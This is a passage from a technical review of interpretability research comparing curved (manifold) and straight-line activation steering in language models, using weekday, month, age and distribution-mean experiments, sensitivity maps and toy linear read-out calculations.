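Here $p(t)$ is the output at point $t$, and $q$ can be any distribution on the behaviour manifold. The inner sum is the overlap between the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical. A low-energy path keeps the output close to what the model produces without an edit.

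The table gives the average energies, along with the results of two further tests explained below.

| Task | Energy: curve | Energy: straight | Distance correlation: curve | Distance correlation: straight | Reverse test R²: optimised | Reverse test R²: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
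| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The straight path had between 2.6 and 3 times the energy of the curved one in all four tasks, but both energies are small for weekdays. Dividing them by 50 gives an average overlap with the nearest natural output of about 0.98 on the straight path and 0.99 on the curve. The two paths barely differ for neighbouring days, which make up a third of weekday pairs, so the average understates the effect for distant days. For ages, the overlap is about 0.76 on the straight path and 0.90 on the curve, so even the curved path produces outputs noticeably different from natural ones.

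"Natural" here means close to a curve through the average output for each value. Wurgaft and colleagues describe this curve as a tractable stand-in for everything the model might produce. But a model can also be naturally unsure of its answer. In a separate experiment, they asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 weekday questions with additions of up to 20 days. Grouping the centroids by the size of the addition gave a series of circles, arranged roughly like a curved cylinder. Steering around the circles for additions of up to 15 kept the days in order, but the answers were less certain for larger additions. An answer spread over several days can therefore have high energy on the easy questions but be normal for a harder one.

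Another complication is that the straight edit replaces the whole activation, while the curved edit replaces only the 64 principal components. For weekdays this should hardly matter if the researchers ran PCA on just the 49 prompts they list. Activations for 49 prompts can vary around their average in at most 48 independent directions, so 64 components would capture all the variation between them. For ages, with 909 prompts, the part of the activation outside the 64 components could make a real difference.

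In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both the line and the spline to the 64 components. They also trained a network to find paths based on how much the model's outputs differ, without labelled centroids or a prescribed order. Its paths had 12 times lower energy on weekdays and 2.4 times lower on months, but did worse than the simpler methods on letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues warn that the comparison is uneven because the learned paths replaced the whole activation, which they think partly explains their method's success in reaching the target answer. By the same reasoning, replacing the whole activation may have helped the straight edit in the original experiment. The weekday result suggests that the spline isn't the only path to natural outputs, and perhaps not the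 best one.

### What a linear read-out would produce

Two idealised models show whether a linear read-out could produce the same contrast. The numbers below are calculated from these models rather than measured in a real one. In both, a day's logit is a dot product, and the only later step converts the logits into probabilities.

In the first example, each day has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, and its centroid lies at distance 1 along that direction. A day's logit is eight times the activation's coordinate along the day's direction. In the second example, the centroids are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 in a flat plane, and a day's logit is five times the coordinate along its direction. At Monday's centroid, the probability of Monday is 99.8% in the first example and 76% in the second.

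The table shows the output halfway from Monday to Thursday. In the first example, the curved path is a cubic spline through all seven centroids in calendar order, like the one fitted to the real activations.

| Arrangement | Path | Monday and Thursday, each | Tuesday and Wednesday, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per day | Straight line | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| One direction per day | Spline | below 0.01 | 0.49 |
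| Flat plane with a circle | Straight line | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Flat plane with a circle | Arc | 0.02 | 0.48 |

When each day has its own direction, the straight path reproduces the jump. Between 40% and 60% of the way along the line, Monday's probability falls from 80% to 16% while Thursday's rises from 16% to 80%, and no other day ever reaches 1%. The spline still takes the output through the days in order, although the days don't form a ring here because each is equally far from every other. The order of the outputs comes entirely from the order in which the curve passes through the centroids.

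In the flat plane, Tuesday and Wednesday are the most likely outputs even on the straight path, but the output is spread out, as in the earlier example of a linear read-out. The same effect can explain the unrelated words without any later layer malfunctioning. Suppose that all other tokens together have a fixed logit of 1.5. They then get about 2% of the probability at Monday's centroid and 2% halfway along the arc. Halfway along the straight line, where the logits for the days are small, they get 32%, compared with 20% each for Tuesday and Wednesday.

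A curve through the centroids of Tuesday and Wednesday therefore gives ordered outputs under every account. Under the separate-states account, the path passes through the right states one after another. Wurgaft and colleagues took the order of the weekdays from the activations. That order is good evidence that the days lie around a ring in sequence, but the evidence comes from the positions of the centroids before any steering. For letters and ages, the researchers supplied the order.

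The failures of the straight path are more informative because they count against the single-direction account, which predicts that a straight edit will pass through the intermediate values in order. The results for letters and ages are especially strong evidence against that account, because these values have a beginning and an end and would fit on an axis. The jumps also suggest that the plane of the circle does not fully explain the weekday results. A linear read-out of that plane alone would rank Tuesday and Wednesday highest halfway to Thursday. The jump could come from extra dimensions in which each day differs from its neighbours, or from a nonlinear step in the last few layers.

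The choice of layer also matters. We would expect something like one direction per day this close to the output, because the model will soon score each day's name with that name's own vector. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring at layer 2 instead, the output changed in steps.

### Distances along the two curves

Before editing anything, Wurgaft and colleagues checked whether values that are far apart on the activation curve are also far apart on the behaviour curve. They measured distances along each curve and correlated them, then repeated the comparison using straight-line distances between the activations. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 using distances along the activation curve and 0.89 using straight-line distances. For ages, it was 0.999 and 0.36. They conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry, apart from scale.

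The high correlations along the curve are not very surprising. Both curves pass through the values in the same order, and the distance between two values is the sum of the gaps between them. If the gaps are roughly equal on each curve, the two sets of distances must correlate strongly, whatever shape the curves have. Even seven perpendicular directions would give an almost perfect correlation, because a spline through them in calendar order has equal gaps. The correlation for months is lower, at 0.89, probably because their gaps are less even.

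The straight-line correlations are more informative about the shape. On a perfect circle, straight-line distance would have a correlation of about 0.98 with distance around the circle. The measured 0.89 for weekdays suggests that their curve is uneven or bends out of its plane. The 0.36 for ages rules out anything close to an evenly spaced line, which would give a correlation of nearly 1. But a flat subspace with many dimensions could also give a correlation this low if the ages had largely separate directions, because distant ages would then all be about equally far apart.

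### A grid of words and a car in a valley

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested concepts with two dimensions. They fitted a curved sheet through the activations for the 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words described earlier, using prompts of 2,048 words. Moving along one dimension of the sheet changed the predicted position in that dimension and left the other almost unchanged, while straight edits again caused jumps. Distances on the activation sheet correlated at 0.99 with distances on the corresponding sheet of outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight lines. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

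However, the researchers gave the sheet the true grid coordinates and made it pass through every centroid, so a path along it passes through the neighbouring words, just as a path along the weekday spline passes through the neighbouring days.

In another experiment, a recurrent network learned to predict the next video frame of a car trying to drive out of a valley. The car's position varies continuously, and the network saw frames from all along the track, so the points between two positions correspond to real situations. The researchers moved the representation of a frame from a lower position on the hill to a higher one in 20 steps. The decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly when the steps followed the fitted curve. With steps along the straight line, the car appeared blurred or in an ambiguous place, then jumped to its destination.

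These frames are stronger evidence than the accompanying statistics. The correlation between distances was 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 in a straight line, but this network doesn't produce probabilities for positions. Wurgaft and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the distance between an activation and points on the fitted activation curve. Since they used the activation curve to define "behaviour", we should expect the two to match closely.

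The size of the effect should depend on how strongly the data are curved. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested this on artificial data with adjustable curvature. The gap between straight and nonlinear steering grew with the curvature, and in the most curved cases the nonlinear edits deviated about a third as much as the straight ones. The test measures only the size of the deviation, because no network processes the data and so any harm from deviating can't be observed.

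### Working backwards from the outputs

In the reverse test, Wurgaft and colleagues started from the outputs. They chose 20 points along the behaviour manifold between two values and searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search began with the straight line between the two centroids. An optimiser then adjusted ten control points of a smooth path until the model's outputs matched the chosen points as closely as possible. It could change only the first 32 principal components.

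The optimised path moved towards the activation curve, although the search never used that curve. An $R^2$ of 1 means that a path lies exactly on the curve. For weekdays, the optimised path had an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Months and letters gave similar results, but for ages the optimised path reached only 0.47.

This result shows that the straight line is a poor way to get natural outputs, and that the search finds a better path near the fitted curve. But the required outputs already include "mostly Tuesday" and "mostly Wednesday", so the optimiser has to find activations that the model reads as Tuesday and Wednesday. In the flat-plane example, each output corresponds to exactly one point in the plane, so outputs taken from the arc would lead the optimiser back to the arc. The reverse test would therefore also succeed if the read-out were linear.

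In the video experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the search with the shortest route between the two end distributions, without requiring that route to stay near natural outputs. The optimised activations then left the curve. The search finds activations that match the outputs it is given, and these activations follow the curve only when the outputs come from the behaviour manifold.

Many different activations can give the same output, so even natural outputs don't determine a single path. For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty to stop the optimiser from drifting to activations with an unusually large norm. They also computed $R^2$ using only the directions that contain 99% of the variation along the activation curve, so the optimised path could stray in other directions without lowering the score.

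### Moving a mean without changing the spread

In the experiments of Sarfati and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B can express the values between the endpoints in its output. The model infers a normal distribution from about 100 numbers in its prompt. The prompts with means of 300 and 700 shared a standard deviation of 100.

A good edit halfway between them would therefore give a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. The straight edit made the distribution much too wide, while following a spline through the average activations kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

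This distortion doesn't follow merely from taking a straight line through a linear read-out. Suppose that the model's outputs are exact normal distributions and that its logits depend linearly on the activation. Apart from a constant, the logit of a number $n$ is then $-(n-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. At the midpoint of the line, each logit is the average of its values at the two ends:

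$$-\frac12\left[\frac{(n-300)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{(n-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = -\frac{(n-500)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\frac{200^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The last term is the same for every number, so it doesn't affect the probabilities. The result is exactly the desired distribution, with a mean of 500 and an unchanged spread. In logit space, exact normal distributions with the same spread lie along a straight line.

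Small departures from the normal shape are enough to change this. Suppose the model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the numbers from 0 to 999, and the rest follows a normal distribution exactly. The standard deviation is then about 105 at each end but about 190 at the midpoint of the straight line. This happens because averaging logits gives great weight to very small probabilities. Nearly normal outputs and a linear read-out can therefore produce a large distortion together. However, this calculation ignores the rescaling before the last step, and Sarfati and colleagues do not test whether the tails cause the widening in Llama.

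The spline's success also has a simple explanation. Sarfati and colleagues mapped the curve using means from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. If the spline passes through the average activation for 500, the edit towards 500 largely replaces one known value with another. A better test would fit the spline without prompts whose means are near 500.

They also steered with the directions of their linear probes, each of which detects one value of the mean. Adding the difference between the directions for 700 and 300 again distorted the distribution. Changing the direction gradually from one value to the next kept the standard deviation steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. This method uses a sequence of linear directions, so its partial success supports the flat-subspace account at least as much as the manifold account.

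Finally, Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the mean and the spread contribute separately to the activation. They added the change caused by a new mean to the change caused by a new standard deviation, and compared the result with real activations for prompts in which both had changed. The two did not match. This looks like a failure of addition, the property that Olah considered most important. But for an exact normal distribution, the logit of $n$ is

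$$n\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma^2} - n^2\,\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}$$

plus a constant. The contributions add up if the two variables are $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $1/\sigma^2$, but not if they are $\mu$ and $\sigma$. As with the Othello pieces, a representation can look nonlinear because the researchers described it with the wrong variables.

### Controls for the weekday paths

Three changes to the weekday experiment would help distinguish between these explanations. Wurgaft and colleagues report none of them in the main text or the appendices.

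One test is to replace the curve with straight segments through the same centroids, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. In the flat-plane example, Tuesday and Wednesday each receive 48% at the midpoint between them, on both the segment and the arc. If the segments had the same energy as the spline in Llama, the advantage of manifold steering would come from visiting the intermediate days, not from the shape of the curve between them.

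A second control is to fit the curve through the days in a shuffled order, such as Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday and Friday. The energy would have to be computed with a behaviour manifold in the same order, since one in calendar order would penalise every mixture of Monday and Thursday. This curve should work as well as the original if each day has its own direction, but worse if the model reads the days from a ring or a flat plane, because the shuffled curve repeatedly cuts across the interior.

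The third is to leave Wednesday out of the fit and move from Tuesday to Thursday. If each day had its own direction, Wednesday's probability would stay below 1% all the way, whereas with the flat plane it would be the top answer halfway along either path. So an output of "Wednesday" would be evidence against separate directions. Ages would be a better test than weekdays because the researchers could leave out dozens of them and compare each predicted activation with the model's real one.

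## Whether points between known values mean anything

Wednesday is a real day even when a researcher leaves it out of a fit, but no day of the week lies between Tuesday and Wednesday on the ring. If the model uses position along the curve, as the manifold account holds, points between them should still represent something. The natural candidate is time of day, with late Tuesday a little closer to Wednesday than early Tuesday.

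An experiment by Engels and colleagues supports the idea that points between known values mean something. They wrote phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" for each day, and projected Mistral's layer 30 activations onto the plane of the seven unmodified day names. The "very early" version of each day lay closer to the previous day, and the "very late" version lay closer to the next. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

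Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a single period of 100 to GPT-J's activations, leaving out every number that ends in 3. They then projected the omitted numbers (3, 13, ..., 93) into the space of the helix. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95, and they take this as evidence of a true nonlinear manifold. However, the model had already learned these numbers like any others, and only the fit left them out. The result shows that positions change smoothly from one whole number to the next, which they would also do on a straight axis, but it doesn't show that the model can use a point between whole numbers, such as 92.5.

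Neither observation involves an edit, so neither shows that later layers use these positions. Kantamneni and Tegmark did patch left-out numbers in a separate test, but these too were all whole numbers.

Gupta and colleagues directly tested whether the weekday ring is continuous between the days. To count as continuous, ordinary inputs had to produce activations between the days, and those activations had to affect the output as intermediate values would. They found little evidence that the ring meets either condition. Engels and Michaud commented on a draft of the study, and nobody seems to have published a reply yet.

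### Equal steps with unequal effects

The main experiment used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Gupta and colleagues moved the layer 2 activation at the weekday token around the fitted spline in equal steps and measured how much the model's output at the full stop changed. They avoided weekday sums because a question whose answer must be a day might make any representation look discrete. The seven day names receive 74% of the probability at the answer position in the sums, compared with 2% after these sentences.

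The output hardly changed while the activation was near the point for a day, and changed quickly between those points, so a full trip around the ring produced seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother change, consistent with what Wurgaft and colleagues saw at that layer.

Steps in the output do not by themselves rule out a linear read-out, because turning logits into probabilities also creates steps. In the idealised flat plane, if each day's logit is five times the activation's coordinate in that day's direction, the output changes 1.2 times as fast halfway between two days as it does at a day. If the logit is ten times the coordinate, the ratio is 2.6. But Gupta and colleagues found the same slow and fast stretches in the residual stream itself, from layer 3 to layer 31, and the contrast grew over the layers.

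### A map of sensitivity

To see how the model responds around the ring as well as along it, they computed the Jacobian. This is a table of how much each coordinate of the layer-28 activation changes when one coordinate of the layer-2 activation changes slightly:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial h^{28}_i}{\partial h^{2}_j}, \qquad \lVert J\rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2}.$$

The Frobenius norm on the right summarises the table in one number. It is proportional to the typical response to a small push of fixed length in a random direction. A high value means the later layers are sensitive at that point.

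With $\mu$ for the centre of the ring and $\sigma(u)$ for the point on the spline at coordinate $u$, they evaluated the norm at the points

$$p(u,r) = \mu + r\,\big(\sigma(u)-\mu\big),$$

using 56 positions around the ring and 17 radii, from the centre out to 1.6 times the ring's radius. The map has seven minima, one at each day. Each minimum extends outwards along a line from the centre, like a spoke, which explains the paper's title.

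They also measured how the later layers respond to pushes in particular directions. For points on the ring, the table shows how many times more sensitive these layers are between the days than at the days themselves.

| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
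| All directions together (Frobenius norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The large effect is along the ring, which is one direction among thousands, so it barely affects the Frobenius norm. If the later layers were a fixed linear map, the Jacobian would be the same everywhere and the last row would be exactly 1. The first row could still differ from 1, because the spline points in a different direction at each point. On an ideal ring where the later layers treat all seven days alike, a linear map can make sensitivity along the spline at most about 2.4 times as high at the midpoints as at the days. The ratios for Llama and Mistral exceed this limit, so their steps need a nonlinear explanation, but the ratio for GPT-2 XL is within it.

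Gupta and colleagues also use the map to judge which activations are natural. They rely on earlier work, including *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which found regions where small changes to an activation have little effect, separated by sensitive boundaries. If natural activations lie in such regions, low sensitivity at the seven days and high sensitivity elsewhere would suggest that only the days are natural states. This argument is weaker than the staircase because it depends mostly on the Frobenius norm, which differs by only 12% in Llama and hardly at all in GPT-2 XL. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of the stable regions is unsettled, and that low sensitivity may not reliably identify natural activations.

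The seven minima might also come from the vocabulary, since each day has its own word. To test this, the researchers removed the day names from the output by setting their logits to minus infinity. The effect shrank but the seven peaks remained, so the day names explain only part of the pattern. Random sets of other words also showed the pattern, and the words that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays.

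One could also object that the spline takes the wrong route between the days. A natural path from Monday to Tuesday, along which the later layers respond evenly, might exist elsewhere in activation space. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of spline as Wurgaft and colleagues, so the objection would also apply to manifold steering.

### Late on Tuesday

The staircase shows that small movements around a day have little effect on the later layers. That could be because the hour rarely matters for what follows "she missed her train". A fairer test would be to prompt the model for the hour.

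Gupta and colleagues first repeated Engels and colleagues' observation using clock times, in sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday." Early times shifted the activation towards the previous day and late times towards the next, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented the hours of the week evenly, each hour would take up about 2.1 degrees, and 11 pm would be about 24 degrees from noon. The largest shift they measured corresponds to about three hours.

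Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy" and "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size. This weakens the original observation but doesn't fully explain it, because the temporal phrases shifted the days in a consistent direction. That may be because texts about late Monday often go on to mention Tuesday.

Almost all the information about clock time lay outside the weekday plane. The plane contained only 0.2% of the variation between the average activations for different hours, and the main axis for clock time was at 88 degrees to it.

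The researchers then edited the weekday token in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They estimated the predicted hour by adding up the probabilities of 625 ways of writing a time and taking an average that treats the 24 hours as a circle. The test covered 84 prompts, with edits at each layer from 2 to 28, and compared three directions:

- **Along the ring**, up to halfway to the next or previous day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.
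- **From early to late**, using the average difference between activations for late and early times, with the part along the ring removed. This moved the prediction by −1.8 hours in one direction and +1.1 hours in the other.
- **A random direction** at right angles to the ring. The change was less than 0.03 hours.

All three edits had the same length. On a clock with seven evenly spaced days, moving halfway to the next day should shift the time by 12 hours. The early-to-late edit worked, so the model's prediction can respond to an edit of this size at this token, and a general failure of the method doesn't explain the result.

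This is the study's strongest evidence against a continuous weekday ring, because the experiment tested a specific meaning for the points between days and found that the model represents that meaning elsewhere. The result also fits the linear accounts, since a straight vector was enough to make the predicted time earlier or later. However, it rules out only that meaning, and a defender of the manifold account could propose another.

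### Doubt between two days

The points between days might instead represent uncertainty. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered between neighbouring days at layer 28, probability shifted smoothly from one day to the other, so the midpoint between Monday and Tuesday could mean "Monday or Tuesday".

Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording had five levels, ranging from "always" for one day and "never" for the other to the reverse. They read the activation at the full stop in layer 28 of Llama and located it in the weekday plane. If the ring represents uncertainty, the activation for a prompt that favors neither day should lie halfway along the arc between the two days.

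The activations formed two groups, each lined up with the spoke from the ring's centre to one of the two days. As the wording became more balanced between the days, the activations moved inwards along their spokes. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while their angle from the nearest spoke stayed at about a fifth of the gap between days. When the prompt favoured the other of the two days, 76% to 95% of the activations lined up with that day's spoke. Averaging the two groups would have produced a point between the spokes, where few of the activations lie.

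The result also counts against the model storing doubt by averaging the vectors for the two days. An even mixture of Monday and Wednesday would point towards Tuesday, at 62% of the ring's radius. But movement along a spoke fits Olah's definition of linearity, with confidence in the day as the intensity. The finding therefore fits both the flat-subspace account and the separate-states account that Gupta and colleagues prefer.

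Five other sets of wordings, including "perhaps" and stated percentages, gave the same pattern. For neighbouring days, however, the spokes were too close together to separate the two groups cleanly, so the test is least informative about the stretches between neighbours, which are the ones in dispute. The researchers also only observed a late layer, and did not edit the distance from the centre to see whether the model became less certain.

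### Weekdays in ordinary text

Invented prompts might not reveal what the points between days represent, so Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane and analysed the rest.

The activations form seven separate clusters once shifts common to all seven days are removed. Without that correction, they seem to fill the gaps, because activations for a single day are typically 0.65 ring radii from their centroid and neighbouring centroids are only 0.90 radii apart. This spread could mean that the text moves a day around the ring, or that it shifts all seven days together. To tell which, the researchers replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This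 reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii.

Subtracting an average always removes some scatter, but if the shifts of the seven days were unrelated, it would have reduced the scatter only from 0.65 to about 0.60. Most of the scatter must therefore come from a shift that all seven days share. This means the text and the day contribute to the activation roughly by addition, as Olah's definition requires, and an activation between two centroids may represent an ordinary Tuesday in an unusual sentence.

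The choice of excerpts limits what this test could find. Every excerpt ends with one of the seven day names. Values between the days seem more likely to appear at words such as "midweek" or "weekend", or at the end of a phrase such as "the night before Tuesday". The researchers also took the activations from layer 28. By that depth, editing the weekday token no longer changed the answers to weekday sums, so the test could have missed intermediate values used in earlier layers.

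### Why the layer of the edit matters

The difference between a staircase at layer 2 and a smooth curve at layer 28 does not require two different kinds of representation. Let $x$ be a position between two days, from −1 at Monday to 1 at Tuesday, and suppose that each layer pushes it very slightly towards the nearer day:

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.02\,x\,(1-x^2).$$

A small displacement grows by 2% per layer at the midpoint between two days and shrinks by 4% per layer at a day. From layer 2 to layer 28, this makes the midpoint 4.8 times as sensitive as the days. Over the last three layers, the ratio is only 1.2. The same weak nonlinearity would therefore look like a staircase after an early edit and almost like a straight line after a late one.

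Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, found this dependence in GPT-2 Large. They gradually moved the activation between its values on two prompts that differed only in their last token, and varied both the layer they edited and the layer they measured. The steps were sharper when more layers separated the two. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the steps, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

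The smooth response at layer 28 is weak evidence for a continuous representation, because few layers remain to create steps. The staircase at layer 2 is not specific evidence about weekdays either, because Shinkle and Heimersheim saw steps between ordinary pairs of prompts, though some pairs gave nearly straight curves. To interpret the weekday staircase, we need to know whether a concept with real intermediate values also produces one.

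In the weekday sums, the two edits also target different days, since the layer-2 edit changes the day in the question and the layer-28 edit changes the day in the answer. The answer can't be edited at layer 2 because the model hasn't computed it yet. A layer-2 probe at the answer position identified the day only 12% of the time, slightly below chance. Both results could therefore be right if the model represents the day in the question with discrete states and the answer more smoothly.

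### Concepts that have values in between

Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays may be especially likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

Release dates come closer to a continuous concept. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, with each date recorded as a decimal year. His method looks for smooth functions $f_k$ of the date $z$ that a linear probe can predict from the activation, and then finds the vector $u_k$ that goes with each function. Together, they give a curve:

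$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + u_3 f_3(z).$$

To steer Llama 2-7b towards a date, Modell added $100\,\phi(z)$ to the activation at the last token of the title and asked for the year of release. He tried each target year on 1,400 works that he had not used to fit the curve, and scored an edit by the probability of an answer within two years of the target. The edits partly worked, with the largest effects at layers 8 and 14, but the results depended heavily on the target year. Edits from layer 20 onwards had no effect. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when the target was in the 1950s.

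This experiment steers the model towards dozens of closely spaced targets, and its answers tend to follow them. However, every target was a whole year within the range used to fit the curve, and Modell did not compare steering along the curve with steering along a straight line. A stronger version would leave out the 1970s, fit the curve to the other decades and steer towards 1975. Even then, the model can answer only with a whole year, so a fine-grained list of separate states could produce the same result.

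Intermediate values are easier to supply with images. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) used sequences of 11 images in which a colour changed gradually from yellow to red, a line grew into a square, or a standing figure tilted until it lay flat. The activations of a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, changed in a way consistent with continuity, although training on language could have reduced the images to a few named categories. But this is another observation made without editing the activations, and the paper projected them onto straight concept directions.

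A full test could fit a curve to activations for many hues, leaving out those between red and yellow. The researcher would use the curve to predict the activation for a particular orange and compare it with the activation that an orange image produces. This comparison is impossible for a point between Monday and Tuesday. The researcher would then write the predicted activation into an early layer while the model processes a red image. If the representation is continuous, the whole output should match the output for the real orange image. A sensitivity map along the curve could then show whether sensitivity is low at all hues or only at those with common names.

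The question "What colour is this?" has only a few likely one-word answers, as does a weekday sum, so the model's answers could change in steps even if the representation changes smoothly. Asking which of two patches is closer to yellow would allow finer distinctions.

Colour is less suitable for comparing straight and curved edits, because a straight line between two opposite hues leaves the circle of hues but passes near grey, which is still a real colour. Position on a closed loop, such as a train's place on a circular railway line, would separate the two kinds of edit better. The train is never in the middle of the loop, so a straight edit across the circle would pass through positions absent from the model's training data.

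## Whether leaving the manifold breaks later computation

A straight edit from Monday to Thursday leaves the weekday ring, and the model's output gets worse along the way. This suggests, but does not show, that the later layers require a point on the ring. Sarfati and colleagues argue similarly that straight edits to the mean of a normal distribution push the model's predictions "off the data manifold", so steering should follow the curve.

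Researchers reason this way even when they have not fitted a curve. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that stronger steering moves activations further from the manifold on average, and that this explains most of the loss of capability. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) interprets rising perplexity and repetition under strong steering as a sign that the model has left the manifold. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so higher is worse.)

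"Manifold" here can mean either the curve for one concept, such as the weekday ring, or the whole region that unedited activations occupy. That region is much wider than the ring. In the web text that Gupta and colleagues examined, activations for a single day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from that day's centroid. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Tuesday is only 0.1 radii inside the ring, so an edit can leave the curve and stay well within the region. An edit can also leave the region without changing the day's position on the ring, for instance by pushing the activation far along an unrelated direction. If such an edit damages the output, we can't learn anything about the ring from the damage.

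### Editing every point of the disc

Engels and colleagues moved Mistral 7B's activations off the circle at layer 5. They set the position in the circle's plane to points at 100 angles and 21 radii, from the centre out to twice the circle's radius, and held the rest of the activation at its average. For each of several durations, they recorded which day had the highest logit. The predicted day followed the angle across the disc, so leaving the circle need not break the computation. They conclude that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

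A linear read-out of a flat plane produces the same map. In the read-out from the earlier examples, the logit of day $d$ at radius $r$ and angle $\theta$ is

$$s_d = k\,r\cos(\theta-\theta_d),$$

where $\theta_d$ is the day's own angle and $k$ is a constant. Changing $r$ multiplies all seven logits by the same factor, so the top day stays the same. The disc divides into seven wedges that meet at the centre. With $k=5$, Monday's probability at Monday's angle is 22% at a radius of 0.1, 76% on the circle and 96% at twice the circle's radius. Moving outwards takes the activation away from the circle and makes the answer more certain.

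A read-out that picks the nearest centroid also gives wedges. The squared distance from an activation $h$ to the centroid $c_d$ is

$$\lVert h-c_d\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,h^{\top}c_d + \lVert c_d\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the same for every day. If all the centroids have the same length, the last term is too, and only the dot product affects the choice. The sweep therefore fits both the separate-states account and the flat-subspace account. It also fits a manifold account in which later layers use the angle and ignore the radius. The wedges count against the single-direction account, because a single axis would divide the disc into parallel stripes.

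The map shows only the day the model scores highest at each point, so it can't show whether the model is nearly undecided close to the centre, as the linear read-out predicts.

*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes a similar test of general ability, in which activations were rotated around a full circle, in steps of 10 degrees, in a plane chosen to control a behaviour. Accuracy on standard benchmarks mostly held up but dropped over one range of angles. Vu and Nguyen attribute the drop to interference from another feature, and say smaller models are more susceptible to this interference.

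### Harmless and pernicious divergence

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) ask when an unnatural activation invalidates an experiment. They call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the set of natural activations for the edit's target class.

Even a simple patch can cause divergence. If Monday is at $(1, 0)$ on the ring and Tuesday is at $(0.62, 0.78)$, copying only Tuesday's second coordinate into Monday gives $(1, 0.78)$, which is 1.27 radii from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the coordinate axes always contain the patched point.

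Grant and colleagues also measured how far edited activations diverge from natural ones in language models, using three common methods: adding a difference between means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping subspaces found by a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). For each method, they computed the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the points of one cloud have to move to turn it into another. The edited activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other. They stress that this does not by itself invalidate the methods.

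Divergence is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on the computation under study. For a function $\psi$ and a set of activations $X$, they define the behavioural null-space as

$$\mathcal N(\psi,X)=\{\,v : \psi(x+v)=\psi(x)\ \text{for all } x\in X\,\}.$$

If $\psi$ is everything the model does after the edited layer, adding such a vector $v$ leaves the output unchanged. Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being tested. In the linear example, pushing Monday's activation outwards along its own ray doesn't change which day is most probable, so it is harmless to the claim that the angle determines the answer. But it changes the probabilities, which matters if the claim is about the model's confidence. Harmlessness also depends on the set $X$, because the vector that pushes Monday's activation outwards would pull Thursday's back across the ring.

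Pernicious divergence activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations in the given context but affects the output after an edit. They illustrate this with a tiny network that has four inputs and three units. A positive total means class A. Each class has two natural activations:

- Class A has $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$.
- Class B has $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$.

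The units compute

$$\max(0,\ 0.75h_1+0.25h_2+0.5h_4-0.5),\quad \max(0,\ h_2-0.5),\quad \max(0,\ h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4).$$

The difference between the class means is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to each class B activation gives the last two rows of the table.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, $(1,0,1,0)$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
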